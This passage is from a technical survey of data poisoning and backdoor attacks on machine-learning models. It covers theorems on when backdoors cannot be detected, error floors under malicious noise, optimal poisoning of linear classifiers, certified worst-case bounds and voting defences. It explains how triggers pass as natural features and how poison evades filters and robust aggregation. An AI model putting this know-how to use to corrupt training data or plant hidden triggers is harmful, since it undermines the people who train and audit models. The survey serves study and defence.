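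Yet the harm at stake is small. If the adversary hides 3% of the points on one side of the centre, the plain mean moves by 0.012, and no other choice with ε = 3% moves it noticeably further, whatever the dimension. Removing this error is intractable, but the error is already smaller than ε.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Other results hold even for detectors with unlimited computing time. With clean Gaussian data in d dimensions, about √d samples are enough to tell whether the mean is zero or at least a fixed distance from zero. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that in Huber's model, every method needs about d samples if the shifted data may also contain a corrupted share equal to one hundredth of that distance. In 10,000 dimensions, this raises the requirement from hundreds of samples to tens of thousands, up to constant factors.

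More data may not help against backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data. They pasted pictures of hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. The resulting model was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another image. An unpoisoned data set in which cats happened to wear hats would have the same effect.

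Natural data already contain such triggers. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", even though no attacker altered the training set. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, antlers make a classifier more likely to predict "deer".

These examples follow the same logic as the points at 5.8 in the previous section, though they do not amount to a theorem. If an innocent process and an attack can produce the same data set, a detector must give the same answer in both cases, and choosing that answer requires an assumption about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions behind the existing defences. Some defenders assume that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and others that learning the backdoor does not help the model on clean examples. An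 attacker who knows the assumption can look for a backdoor that violates it.

They propose an assumption tied to the backdoor's effect. A *feature* is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples with the feature, when exactly k training examples have that feature. The feature's *strength* at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the improvement from one more such example. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed gap, than every other feature that occurs in the same number of training examples. A working backdoor has to be strong at some point, because it takes g from a low value without poison to a high value with it. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

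To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues train many models on random subsets of the data and approximate each example's margin as a weighted sum over the training examples in the subset. They prove that the backdoor examples are the unique solution of an optimisation problem if the gap is large enough compared with the error of this approximation. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard in general, so they use a local search to score the examples and delete those that score highest.

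The defence was tested against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with triggers in 1.5% to 10% of the training images. Without the defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered test images correctly. With it, they classified 83% to 85% correctly for every attack, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The defence used 100,000 trained models per attack.

In one of the eight settings, the assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and a random half of the data already contained so many triggers that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% subsets solved the problem, but the researchers noticed it because they knew which images were poisoned, and a real defender would not have that information.

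### A no-free-lunch theorem for detection

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove an impossibility theorem for backdoor detection. A training set is equally likely to be clean or to contain samples from an attacker's distribution, and the detector must determine which. In the version they analyse, the detector is given the training data and the exact clean distribution, but not the attacker's. The two distributions can overlap in at most a small share β of their probability. Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than a random guess.

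Two very different distributions can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over 10¹² possible records, and an attacker secretly chooses a billion of these records and draws every example from that list. The list covers only 0.1% of the clean distribution, but every entry is a legitimate record, and 1,000 draws will almost certainly contain no repeats. To a defender who doesn't know the list, they look like 1,000 clean examples. Repeats start to reveal the attack only after tens of thousands of draws.

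The theorem's bound for a finite number of possible examples, M, has the same form. To keep the probability of a wrong answer at or below α, the number of training examples N must be at least roughly

√(β M log(1/(2α))).

Pichler and colleagues evaluated the bound for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, needs only a few dozen examples. A heart disease table needs at least 10⁵, and MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, needs at least 10⁹⁴². Pichler and colleagues conclude that designing a universal detector is "an exercise in futility".

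The theorem applies only to detectors that must work against every attack on every clean distribution, so it does not rule out success in specific scenarios. The same paper proves that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small compared with the size of the data set. It also proves that if the possible distributions are restricted so that a learner given clean samples can recognise unfamiliar data, a defender with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one who knows both distributions.

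The numbers are enormous mainly because M counts every possible grid of pixels, nearly all of which look like random noise. The bound allows any distribution over those grids to be the clean one, but photographs and handwritten digits occupy a tiny, highly structured part of that space. So 10⁹⁴² is not an estimate of how many images a defender needs when the clean data are known to be digits.

### Spare capacity and the need to filter

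Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a learner can acquire a backdoor, whereas the results so far concern whether a defender can find one. Their attacker adds a trigger to examples of one class, labels them as the other class, and inserts them into the training set. The trigger must not change an example's true class. The learner then picks a classifier with the fewest training errors from a fixed collection called the *hypothesis class*.

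"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines *memorization capacity* as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which the hypothesis class can assign any combination of labels while still classifying clean data perfectly. In this framework, a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity is at least 1 for the sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, and impossible if it is 0.

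Suppose a linear spam filter has a weight for a word that never appears in clean mail. The weight can take any value without affecting clean messages. If an attacker submits spam that contains the word and labels it legitimate, training will set the weight so that the word overrides the rest of the message. In general, if clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least d − s. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny fraction of the training set.

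By contrast, the capacity is zero if the clean data fill a whole convex region and the classifier is a plane through the origin, because any change to the plane misclassifies some clean data. But full coverage does not always remove the danger. On a line segment filled with clean data, a classifier allowed to switch its answer many more times than the true rule requires can use the extra switches to give wrong answers on intervals too narrow to noticeably affect its accuracy on clean data.

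Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible, but the backdoor may still be detectable. In the spam example, a defender who knows that the word never occurs in clean mail can find every poisoned message by searching for that word. The main-subspace filter uses the same idea, although its threshold may let a faint trigger through.

Manoj and Blum also ask whether a learner could tolerate the poison instead of detecting it. They compare learning a classifier that no allowed trigger can fool with filtering the training set well enough to learn such a classifier from what remains. They prove that the two tasks are nearly equivalent in the data they require. Intuitively, a classifier immune to triggers gives a poisoned example its true label rather than the attacker's, so a mismatch with the training label reveals the poison.

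The equivalence requires that the learner be given the set of allowed triggers and be able to minimise the worst-case error over all of them, which may be computationally intractable. Filtering leads to a robust classifier when up to one third of the training points are corrupted. The converse holds for up to one sixth and requires a learner that tolerates twice the actual share of corrupted points. The theorem covers only mislabelled examples, so it does not apply to the hats on correctly labelled cats.

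### Undetectable corruption and harm

Corruption can be undetectable because it has no effect. The attacker with the secret list of a billion records submits only genuine examples, and a model trained on 1,000 of them would typically be as good as one trained on 1,000 clean draws.

A defender who knows the clean distribution, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, can test for any indiscriminate attack by training a model on the submitted data and measuring its error on fresh clean examples. An error well above what clean training sets of that size produce would expose the attack. To stay hidden from this defender, the attack must keep the excess error it causes within the ordinary variation between clean training sets.

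This argument does not cover two kinds of harm. The first is a backdoor, which leaves the average error unchanged, and the defender does not know which trigger to test. The second arises when the clean distribution is unknown, as in mean estimation, so the defender has no standard to compare the result with. A large trusted sample would provide a standard, but the defender could then estimate the mean from that sample alone.

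A detector may rely on a modest assumption, such as that the covariance is known or that the trigger is stronger than natural features. The assumption can also be wrong, as it was for the text filters discussed in the section on fine-tuning data.

No published theorem yet shows that a harmful poisoning attack can evade every efficient detection method. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can install a backdoor, but leaves provably undetectable triggers as an open problem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) finds no formal guarantee of undetectability among existing poisoning attacks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who reads every weight, but its attacker is a dishonest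 trainer who controls the randomness in the model's first layer.

An attacker who controls only data faces a further restriction. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Because ordinary training learned the rule from those examples, a defender with access to the model's internals and equally many labelled triggers can learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot keep the rule secret as a cryptographic key is kept secret. But the defender needs those labelled triggers first, so the result is useful after an attack has been discovered, but not for screening data before training.

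## Theorems on which learners and data limit the damage

A classifier trained on undetected poison may lose almost no accuracy or a great deal. Every learner is vulnerable to a certain amount of loss, and any further loss depends on how the learner trains and how the clean data are spread.

### The error no learner can rule out

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li study a contamination model called *malicious noise*. Each training example is a correctly labelled draw from the clean distribution with probability 1 − η, and with probability η the adversary chooses it arbitrarily. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the clean distribution and the learner's internal state.

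In this model, no learner that outputs a fixed yes-or-no rule can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). In the proof, the adversary balances the labels on a single input. Suppose one newsletter makes up 3% of clean mail, and two rules are possible that differ only on whether it is spam. Among 1,000 clean examples, 30 are copies of the newsletter with the right label, and the adversary adds 30 copies with the wrong label. The learner receives the same data whichever rule is true, so in one of the two cases it misclassifies the newsletter, which is 3% of test mail. A filter cannot help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the false copies from the correct ones.

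Here, adding 3% poisoned points makes η 2.9%. The floor, η/(1 − η), equals the poison fraction, so it is 3%, an amplification of 1.

If some rule in the learner's class classifies clean data perfectly, then with enough data the learner can reach this floor without a filter by choosing the rule with the fewest training errors. The perfect rule makes at most 30 errors on the 1,030 examples, all on corrupted ones. The chosen rule makes no more errors than that, so it misclassifies at most 30 of the 1,000 clean examples, or 3%.

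Getting close to the floor takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner aiming for error e needs at least on the order of

e/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, where Δ = e/(1 + e) − η and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. With 3% added points, a target of 4% gives about 460 + 107d, and a target of 3.1% gives about 35,000 + 1,060d.

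The floor is lower for a learner that may randomise. If it tosses a coin for each copy of the newsletter, it is wrong half the time under either rule, so it misclassifies 1.5% of test mail. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that randomised learners can in general reach half the floor for deterministic ones, with a sample that grows only linearly in d. Researchers had known since 1999 that no learner could do better than half, but with samples of that size they had only reached six sevenths of the deterministic floor.

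A fixed rule can match the coin toss if no single input is common. Suppose one number decides the class, and the adversary's wrong labels make a range containing 3% of the clean data ambiguous. The learner can put its threshold in the middle of that data and be wrong on 1.5%, whichever class the range belongs to. The full 3% floor therefore depends on inputs that recur often, like the newsletter.

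Other contamination models have different floors:

| What the adversary may do | Fixed rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add 30 points per 1,000 clean ones | 3% | 1.5% |
| Replace 3% of all points | 6% | 4.5%, or 3% if the learner knows how clean inputs are distributed |
| Change 3% of all labels | 6% | 3% |

Replacing a point does damage in two ways, because it removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. If the newsletter made up 6% of mail, 30 replacements would turn 60 correct copies into 30 correct and 30 mislabeled ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) gives a way to convert a learner that withstands added points under any input distribution into one that withstands replacements. The conversion adds about η to the error, which explains the rise from 1.5% to 4.5%, and Blanc proves that this increase cannot be reduced.

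With 3% poison, Koh and colleagues raised a spam classifier's error by 21 percentage points. The floor accounts for at most 3 of those points. Much of the rest arises because a support vector machine minimises the hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes. Minimising mistakes directly is computationally intractable in general for linear classifiers. Kearns and Li show a similar difficulty for rules that require several yes-or-no features to hold at once. Approaching the optimal noise rate quickly with a rule of that form is at least as hard as improving the best approximation algorithm for set cover, a standard hard problem.

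### Fast algorithms for linear classifiers

Fast algorithms can come within a constant factor of the error floor if the clean inputs follow a convenient distribution. Theorists usually state these results as a *noise tolerance*, the largest noise rate η at which an algorithm still reaches a target error e. The floor limits this tolerance to about e.

*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) traces the progress on halfspaces, the theorists' term for linear classifiers. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio reached a tolerance of order e³/log²(d/e), where d is now the number of dimensions. The tolerance depends on the dimension only through a logarithm, but the cube makes the error grow like the cube root of η, which is 0.31 at η = 3% even before the logarithm and the constants are included. Awasthi, Balcan and Long later raised the tolerance to order e,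 which makes the error proportional to η.

In each round, their algorithm takes the points close to its current boundary, reduces the weight of those that contribute too much variance, and fits a new boundary to what remains. The reweighting resembles the spectral filter, but it operates near the boundary, where a small shift changes the most predictions. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) achieves the same tolerance with about d examples, while an earlier analysis needed about d². Other researchers have extended the guarantee to adversaries who replace points.

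All of these guarantees assume that the clean inputs are *isotropic log-concave*, meaning that they have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and the logarithm of their density is concave. Gaussian, exponential and logistic data qualify after suitable scaling. The assumption excludes data with well-separated clusters, heavy tails or an input that recurs often. The labels must also follow a linear rule exactly.

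Email data violates most of these conditions. Word counts are mostly zero, have long tails and are strongly correlated. A defender could rescale them to unit variance, but would have to estimate the covariance from data that may already be poisoned. The theorems show that a fast learner can keep the damage proportional to the amount of poison when the data meets these conditions, so they give no guarantee for a spam filter.

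### The worst attack on a given data set

A standard linear classifier has no such guarantee, but on some data it resists every attack tried so far. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* whether such data are inherently safe or the attacks are just weak.

The attacker may add up to ε poisoned points for every clean one, all from a constraint set C, also called the feasible set. The learner then minimises its average loss on the combined data. An *optimal poisoning attack* chooses points from C that maximise the resulting classifier's error on clean data. A second version replaces the data set with its underlying distribution, and the attacker picks a distribution of poison over C. With enough clean data, the two versions give nearly the same error if the loss has a unique minimum and the error changes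 smoothly with the weights.

Under mild conditions, an attacker can always use the whole budget ε without reducing the damage. If fewer points would do the most damage, the attacker can use the rest of the budget on points that mimic the already poisoned data set, which leaves the best-fitting classifier unchanged. The worst-case harm therefore never falls as ε rises. One version of this argument requires C, the set of points the filter accepts, to contain all the clean data, so it does not apply when the filter rejects some clean points.

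Suya and colleagues solve the problem exactly in one dimension. Two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs with means γ₁ ≤ γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The classifier predicts the sign of wx + b, where w can only be +1 or −1, and poisoned inputs must lie between −u and u. The best attack uses only the two ends of that range, each with the label that belongs to the other side. It then has one of two effects:

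- If the poison is strong enough, w flips sign. The classifier reverses its predictions, and its error becomes Φ((γ₂ − γ₁)/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.
- Otherwise w stays the same and the boundary moves by some distance s. The error becomes the average of Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s)/2σ) and Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s)/2σ).

With class means of −2 and 2 and σ = 1, the clean error is 2.3%. If 3% of the training data is poisoned and w does not flip, the attack moves the boundary by about 0.12 and raises the error by less than 0.1 percentage points. This increase is far below the 3% floor, which applies to the worst clean distribution rather than this one.

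Reversing the classifier is much worse, since it raises the error to 97.7%. The reversed classifier has an average hinge loss of 3.0 on clean data, against 0.08 for the correct one. A poisoned point at the end of the range has a hinge loss of 1 + u under the correct classifier and zero under the reversed one. Training therefore produces the reversed classifier once 0.03(1 + u) exceeds 2.92, at a u of about 96. Clean points almost never lie more than 6 from zero, so even a crude filter would prevent the reversal.

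If the class means are 1 apart, at −0.5 and 0.5, u only has to reach about 27 to cause a flip, which raises the error from 31% to 69%. A flip raises the error more when the classes are widely separated, but it also requires a larger u.

Restricting w to two values makes the change more abrupt than it would be in practice. A real support vector machine can also shrink its weights to reduce the loss from distant points, and Suya and colleagues do not resolve that case.

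### Separation, spread and room for poison

Suya and colleagues extend the three quantities that matter in the one-dimensional example to many dimensions by projecting the data and the constraint set, the region where poisoned points can be placed, onto the weight vector w of the classifier trained on clean data. *Separation* is the distance between the projected class means, *spread* is the standard deviation within the projected classes, and *size* is the length of the projected constraint set.

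Their bound for general data is

error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + size)

for the hinge loss, where "clean loss" is the average loss of the clean classifier on clean data. The derivation is short. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned classifier's error is at most its average loss on clean data. Adding its loss on the poison can only increase the total. The poisoned classifier minimises that total, so the clean classifier's total must be at least as large, and each poisoned point costs the clean classifier at most 1 + size. High separation and low spread keep the clean loss small, while a small constraint set limits the other term.

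The bound is loose. If the projected class means are 4 apart and the size is 17, it allows 3% poison to add 54 percentage points to the clean loss. The section on worst-case bounds covers tighter versions computed for particular data sets.

Suya and colleagues then ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear support vector machines, with 3% poison and no defence. The table shows the result of the most damaging attack on each data set. In each MNIST pair, the task is to tell two digits apart. Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains emails. To make filtered Enron, the researchers removed the 3% of points nearest the clean boundary.

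| Data set | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

With the same learner and amount of poison, the amplification ranges from 0.8 on MNIST 1–7 to about 11 on the two Enron sets. Both ratios are high for the three resistant data sets and very low for Enron. For Dogfish, the paper's text gives about 9 points, but its table gives 7.9.

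Clean error predicts vulnerability poorly. Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error in the table and the largest increase in error, while Adult has the highest clean error and a small increase. But Adult's ratios match its small increase only when they are computed, as in the table, on the test points that the clean model classifies correctly.

Suya and colleagues acknowledge that seven data sets can establish a correlation but not a cause. They also measured the added error using only four known attacks, and an optimal attack could add more. Two smaller experiments support a causal reading. When the researchers changed one factor gradually on MNIST 1–7 and held the other fixed, vulnerability changed gradually too. They also trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from a series of increasingly well-trained neural networks. Better features raised both ratios and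 reduced the added error, which had a correlation of −0.98 with each ratio.

Filters reduce the size of the region where poison can go. On Enron, the attacks raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the sphere and slab filters, and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them. The filters raised separation relative to size from 0.01 to 0.11, but separation relative to spread stayed at 1.18. Although Enron's separation relative to size was then higher than Dogfish's, the attacks still added 26 points of error, more than three times as much as on Dogfish. This comparison suggests that limiting where poison can go helps only modestly when the clean classes are poorly separated.

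### More parameters than the defence can protect

A defender can also change the training procedure. Each step of gradient descent updates the weights using the average *gradient*, where a gradient is the change computed from each example. Some defenders replace this average with a more robust summary, such as the geometric median from the section on displacement or the clipped mean, which shortens every gradient longer than a chosen limit before averaging.

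Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that these two defences fail for linear and logistic regression when the number of parameters D is at least

169 H²/P²,

where H is the number of honest points and P the number of poisoned ones. For any model the attacker wants, there is then very probably a set of P points that makes it a *stationary point*, a place where the robust gradient is zero and training stops.

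In the proof, each honest gradient is a pull on the weights. With the geometric median, each pull has length 1 however extreme the example is, and the attacker can hold the model in place if the honest pulls add up to a pull of length at most P. In linear and logistic regression, an example's gradient points either along its feature vector or in the opposite direction. If feature vectors point in random directions in D dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the direction of the correct model. Hoang shows that the average honest pull then has length at most 12/√D. Allowing for chance variation, the total has length at most 13H/√D, which is at most P when D ≥ 169H²/P².

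With H = 10,000 and P = 100, H/P is 100 and the threshold is 1.69 million parameters. But the theorem does not cover this case, because it also requires H to be at least 6,272 D ln D, which is about 150 billion honest points for a model of this size.

The constants come from the proof, and the true threshold can be far lower. For linear regression on Gaussian features, the average pull is about 0.8/√D, so with a very large number of honest points, 1% poison would be enough at about 6,400 parameters. With only 10,000 honest points, chance matters more, because pulls in random directions add up to about the square root of their number, which is 100. At 1.69 million parameters, the attacker would therefore need about 101 poisoned points.

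In linear regression, the attacker can draw feature vectors from the same distribution as the clean ones and label them according to the model the attacker wants, so a filter that uses only features cannot detect them.

The condition D ≥ 169H²/P² is equivalent to (P/H)√D ≥ 13. The geometric median's error in estimating a mean also grows like ε√d, so Hoang's theorem shows how this weakness can affect a trained model. The theorem does not apply to estimators whose error stays bounded as the dimension grows, such as the spectral filter on suitable data.

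The most doubtful part of Hoang's theorem is the assumption that features are *isotropic*, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Real features usually vary much more in some directions than in others, as Anderson and Phillips's text vectors did. Honest gradients then point in similar directions more often, and the effective number of dimensions may be far smaller than D, so a model with millions of parameters may be safer than the formula suggests. The theorem also proves only that the attacker's stationary point exists, and training might settle somewhere else. A penalty on large weights can also rule out some of the attacker's targets.

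Hoang's experiments used two other robust summaries, the coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean, and showed a similar pattern. On synthetic data with 5,000 honest points, adding parameters first reduced the error and then increased it, and the best number of parameters fell as the poison grew. With the trimmed mean, two poisoned points were enough to seriously harm linear regression. Linear classifiers on random features of MNIST images also got much worse as they grew larger, at poison fractions well under 1%. But the simulated attacker inserted very large gradients directly rather than submitting examples. Limits on pixel values or a sphere filter would restrict an attacker who can only supply data, so these experiments provide little evidence about poison that has passed a filter.

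Hoang offers only informal arguments about neural networks. The section on language model pretraining covers experiments on how harm changes with model size and the amount of poison.

### When every added point has the right label

So far the attacker could choose the labels. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add any number of points but must label each one correctly. It assumes that some rule in the learner's class classifies every point correctly.

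Under that assumption, the attacker cannot raise the overall error much. A learner that makes no training mistakes must still fit all m of the original clean points, and with high probability every rule that does so has an error of at most about d/m, where d is the VC dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if poisoned points vastly outnumber clean ones. If the assumption fails because no linear rule fits the clean data, correctly labelled points in an awkward region can still pull a linear classifier away from the best boundary.

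Individual predictions are less secure. Blum and colleagues measure the *attackable rate*, the probability that an attacker could make the learner misclassify a new test point by adding training points chosen for it. Two learners can train on the same data and make no mistakes on it, yet have very different attackable rates.

One learner picks the smallest interval that contains all the positive examples. If every point's correct label is negative, that interval is empty, and adding correctly labelled points cannot change it. Another learner picks the longest interval that contains no negative example. An attacker can make it misclassify a particular point by adding correctly labelled negatives to the other gaps until the gap around that point is the longest. The attackable rate is 0 for the first learner and 100% for the second.

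For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate, however much data it has, if clean points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. If there is a gap of width γ around the boundary, Blum and colleagues give an algorithm that needs on the order of n(2/γ)ⁿ log(2/γ) examples in n dimensions. For γ = 0.1 and n = 10, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ examples. No algorithm can avoid some exponential growth with the dimension.

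In these results, the attacker can add unlimited points. If the attacker can add at most t, a learner can bring the attackable rate down to r with about dt/r examples, up to constants and logarithms, and for some classes of rules no learner can do so with substantially fewer. With d = 11 (a linear classifier in 10 dimensions), 30 poisoned points and a target of 1%, the formula gives 33,000 examples. The standard support vector machine needs a number of examples exponential in the dimension to keep its attackable rate low, even with a wide gap between the classes and a single poisoned point.

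## Worst-case bounds computed for a given data set

A defender can compute an upper bound on harm for a particular data set without relying on a theorem about a whole class of distributions. This bound is called a *certificate* if it holds for every attack within a stated contamination model, including attacks not yet invented. Experiments with known attacks cannot establish such a bound, because a stronger attack may exist.

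### Three steps to a computable bound

Steinhardt and colleagues computed certificates for a defender who filters the data and then trains a linear classifier on the points that pass. The attacker adds εn poisoned points to n clean ones, and the goal is to find the highest average hinge loss on test data that any such attack could cause. Searching for it directly is intractable in general, because each candidate set of poisoned points leads to a different trained model. They simplify the problem in three steps:

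1. Use the loss on the clean training data in place of the loss on test data. The two are close if the classifier does not overfit.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter. A loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. Let the defender train on all the clean points, including those the filter would have removed. This changes little if the filter removes few important points.

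Step 2 is always valid, but steps 1 and 3 are approximations, and the certificate holds only if both are accurate.

After these steps, the attacker is trying to maximise the same quantity that training minimises. The result is the *minimax loss*

M = max over P, min over θ, of (1/n) [L(θ; clean points) + L(θ; P)],

where L is the summed loss and P is any set of εn points inside the filter's feasible set.

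In this formula, the defender trains after the attacker has chosen the poison. If the defender had to fix θ first, the attacker could do at least as well, so the resulting loss is an upper bound on M. The attacker's best response to a fixed θ is also easy to describe, since it puts all εn points wherever in the feasible set the loss is largest. For every θ, M is therefore at most

U(θ) = average clean loss of θ + ε × largest loss of θ on any feasible point.

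Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.05, and no feasible point has a loss above 2.5. With ε = 0.03, U(θ) is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2.5 = 0.125. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the test error is at most 12.5% if the approximations hold.

Any θ gives a valid bound, even if it isn't the model that the defender ends up with, and a θ with a lower U(θ) gives a tighter one. For example, a classifier with smaller weights might have a clean loss of 0.07 but a largest feasible loss of only 1.2, which lowers the bound to 0.106. The general bound of Suya and colleagues in the previous section comes from the same formula, with the classifier trained on clean data as θ and 1 + size in place of the largest feasible loss.

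### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

Steinhardt and colleagues search for a low U(θ) with an online learning algorithm. In each round, the algorithm finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current θ, records U(θ), and adjusts θ slightly to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that point. For a linear classifier behind sphere and slab filters, it finds this point by solving a small quadratic program for each label.

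After εn rounds, the smallest recorded U(θ) is the upper bound on M. The εn points found in those rounds form a candidate attack, and the loss after training on them is a lower bound on M. If the two bounds are close, no attack can do much better than the candidate, as measured by M.

We can expect the two bounds to be close because the gap between them is at most the online learner's *regret* divided by the number of rounds. Regret is the amount by which the learner's total loss over all rounds exceeds that of the best single θ in hindsight. With suitable step sizes, the average regret per round shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, up to a constant. The number of rounds equals the number of poisoned points, so the guarantee is weakest for small attacks.

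### Results behind sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to support vector machines trained on data that had passed through a combined sphere and slab filter. The filter first used the true class centres, as in the oracle described in the opening section, and then used centres estimated from the poisoned data. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7, Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs, and IMDB contains 25,000 reviews described by 89,527 word features.

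| Data set | Class centres | Poison fraction | Error without poison | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | up to 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | true | up to 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

With the true centres, the certified limits on error at 30% poison were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. The 4% in the table is the highest error from any attack tested, so error could be up to 3 percentage points higher on MNIST-1-7 and 6 points higher on Dogfish without exceeding these limits. On MNIST-1-7 the amplification was at most 0.1. The candidate attack placed most of its points near a single location on the edge of the feasible set. It did more damage than flipping labels or moving poisoned points step by step to raise the test loss. The step-by-step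 method seemed to get stuck in local optima.

On IMDB, 3% poison added 11 points of error, or about 3.7 points for each 1% of poison, even though the filter used the true class centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without helping to separate the classes. The upper bounds for IMDB and the Enron emails were also much looser. Real documents contain whole numbers of words, but the bounds allow fractions because the whole-number problem is hard to solve. For IMDB, even an approximate whole-number solution was too hard to compute, so the attack used a randomly rounded version of the fractional one. The true worst case for text could therefore be well above the 23% error that the attack achieved on IMDB.

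The attacker had much more freedom when the class centres were estimated from the poisoned data. Suppose a class makes up half the clean data, and the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data, all in that class. The poison then forms 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the class's points and moves the estimated centre 37.5% of the way towards the poison's average position. This also rotates the line between the two centres, along which the slab filter measures distance. In the attack on MNIST-1-7, nearly all the poison sat at one location far beyond the other class's centre, where the original filter would have rejected it.

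With 5% poison, the same calculation gives a share of only 9%. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify a training loss of at most 0.12 for MNIST-1-7 at that level. But the bounds are less secure when the centres are estimated. Combining two attacks that each pass the filter can then produce one that does not, so the proof that the upper and lower bounds meet no longer applies. Their algorithm also uses random sampling to divide the poison among at most four locations, and could miss the worst division.

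### Limits of these certificates

The method requires a convex loss, for which every local minimum is also a global one. A neural network's loss is not convex, so an attacker might cause training to end in a poor local minimum that the bound does not cover. The candidate attack may still be useful against such a network, but the upper bound is not valid.

The calculation also needs the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to test a filter during design, on data sets known to be clean. A defender who then deploys the filter on new data has to assume that the clean points in that data resemble those used in the test.

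The approximations can matter too. For step 1, the formal allowance for overfitting is

ρR (2/√n + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))),

where ρ is the largest permitted length of θ, R is the greatest length of an input, and δ is the probability of failure. With MNIST-1-7's 13,007 images and δ = 1%, this is about 0.03ρR. If ρR were 10, the allowance would be 0.31, more than three times the certified loss. The measured test errors suggest that the actual gap was far smaller, but the proof alone does not guarantee it.

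Step 3 assumes that the filter removes few clean points, but Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate their filters with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter alone would discard 30% of the clean points. Koh and colleagues later used a 5% cut, which fits the assumption better but leaves a larger feasible set. Their stronger attacks exploit this larger set, as the next section describes.

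### Voting instead of detecting

A defender can also limit the effect of any single training point. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into k parts, train a separate classifier on each, and have the classifiers vote on each prediction. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself, assigns each example to a part. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.

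Because the part an example is assigned to depends only on that example, adding or deleting one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Replacing an example, or changing its label, counts as a deletion plus an addition, so it can change two votes.

Suppose 150 classifiers vote for the winning class and 80 for the runner-up. At worst, a corrupted point moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 34 such changes, the winner still leads by 116 to 114. The 35th produces a tie at 115, which goes to the lower-numbered class. The prediction is therefore certified against up to 35 added or deleted points if the winner has the lower number, and up to 34 otherwise.

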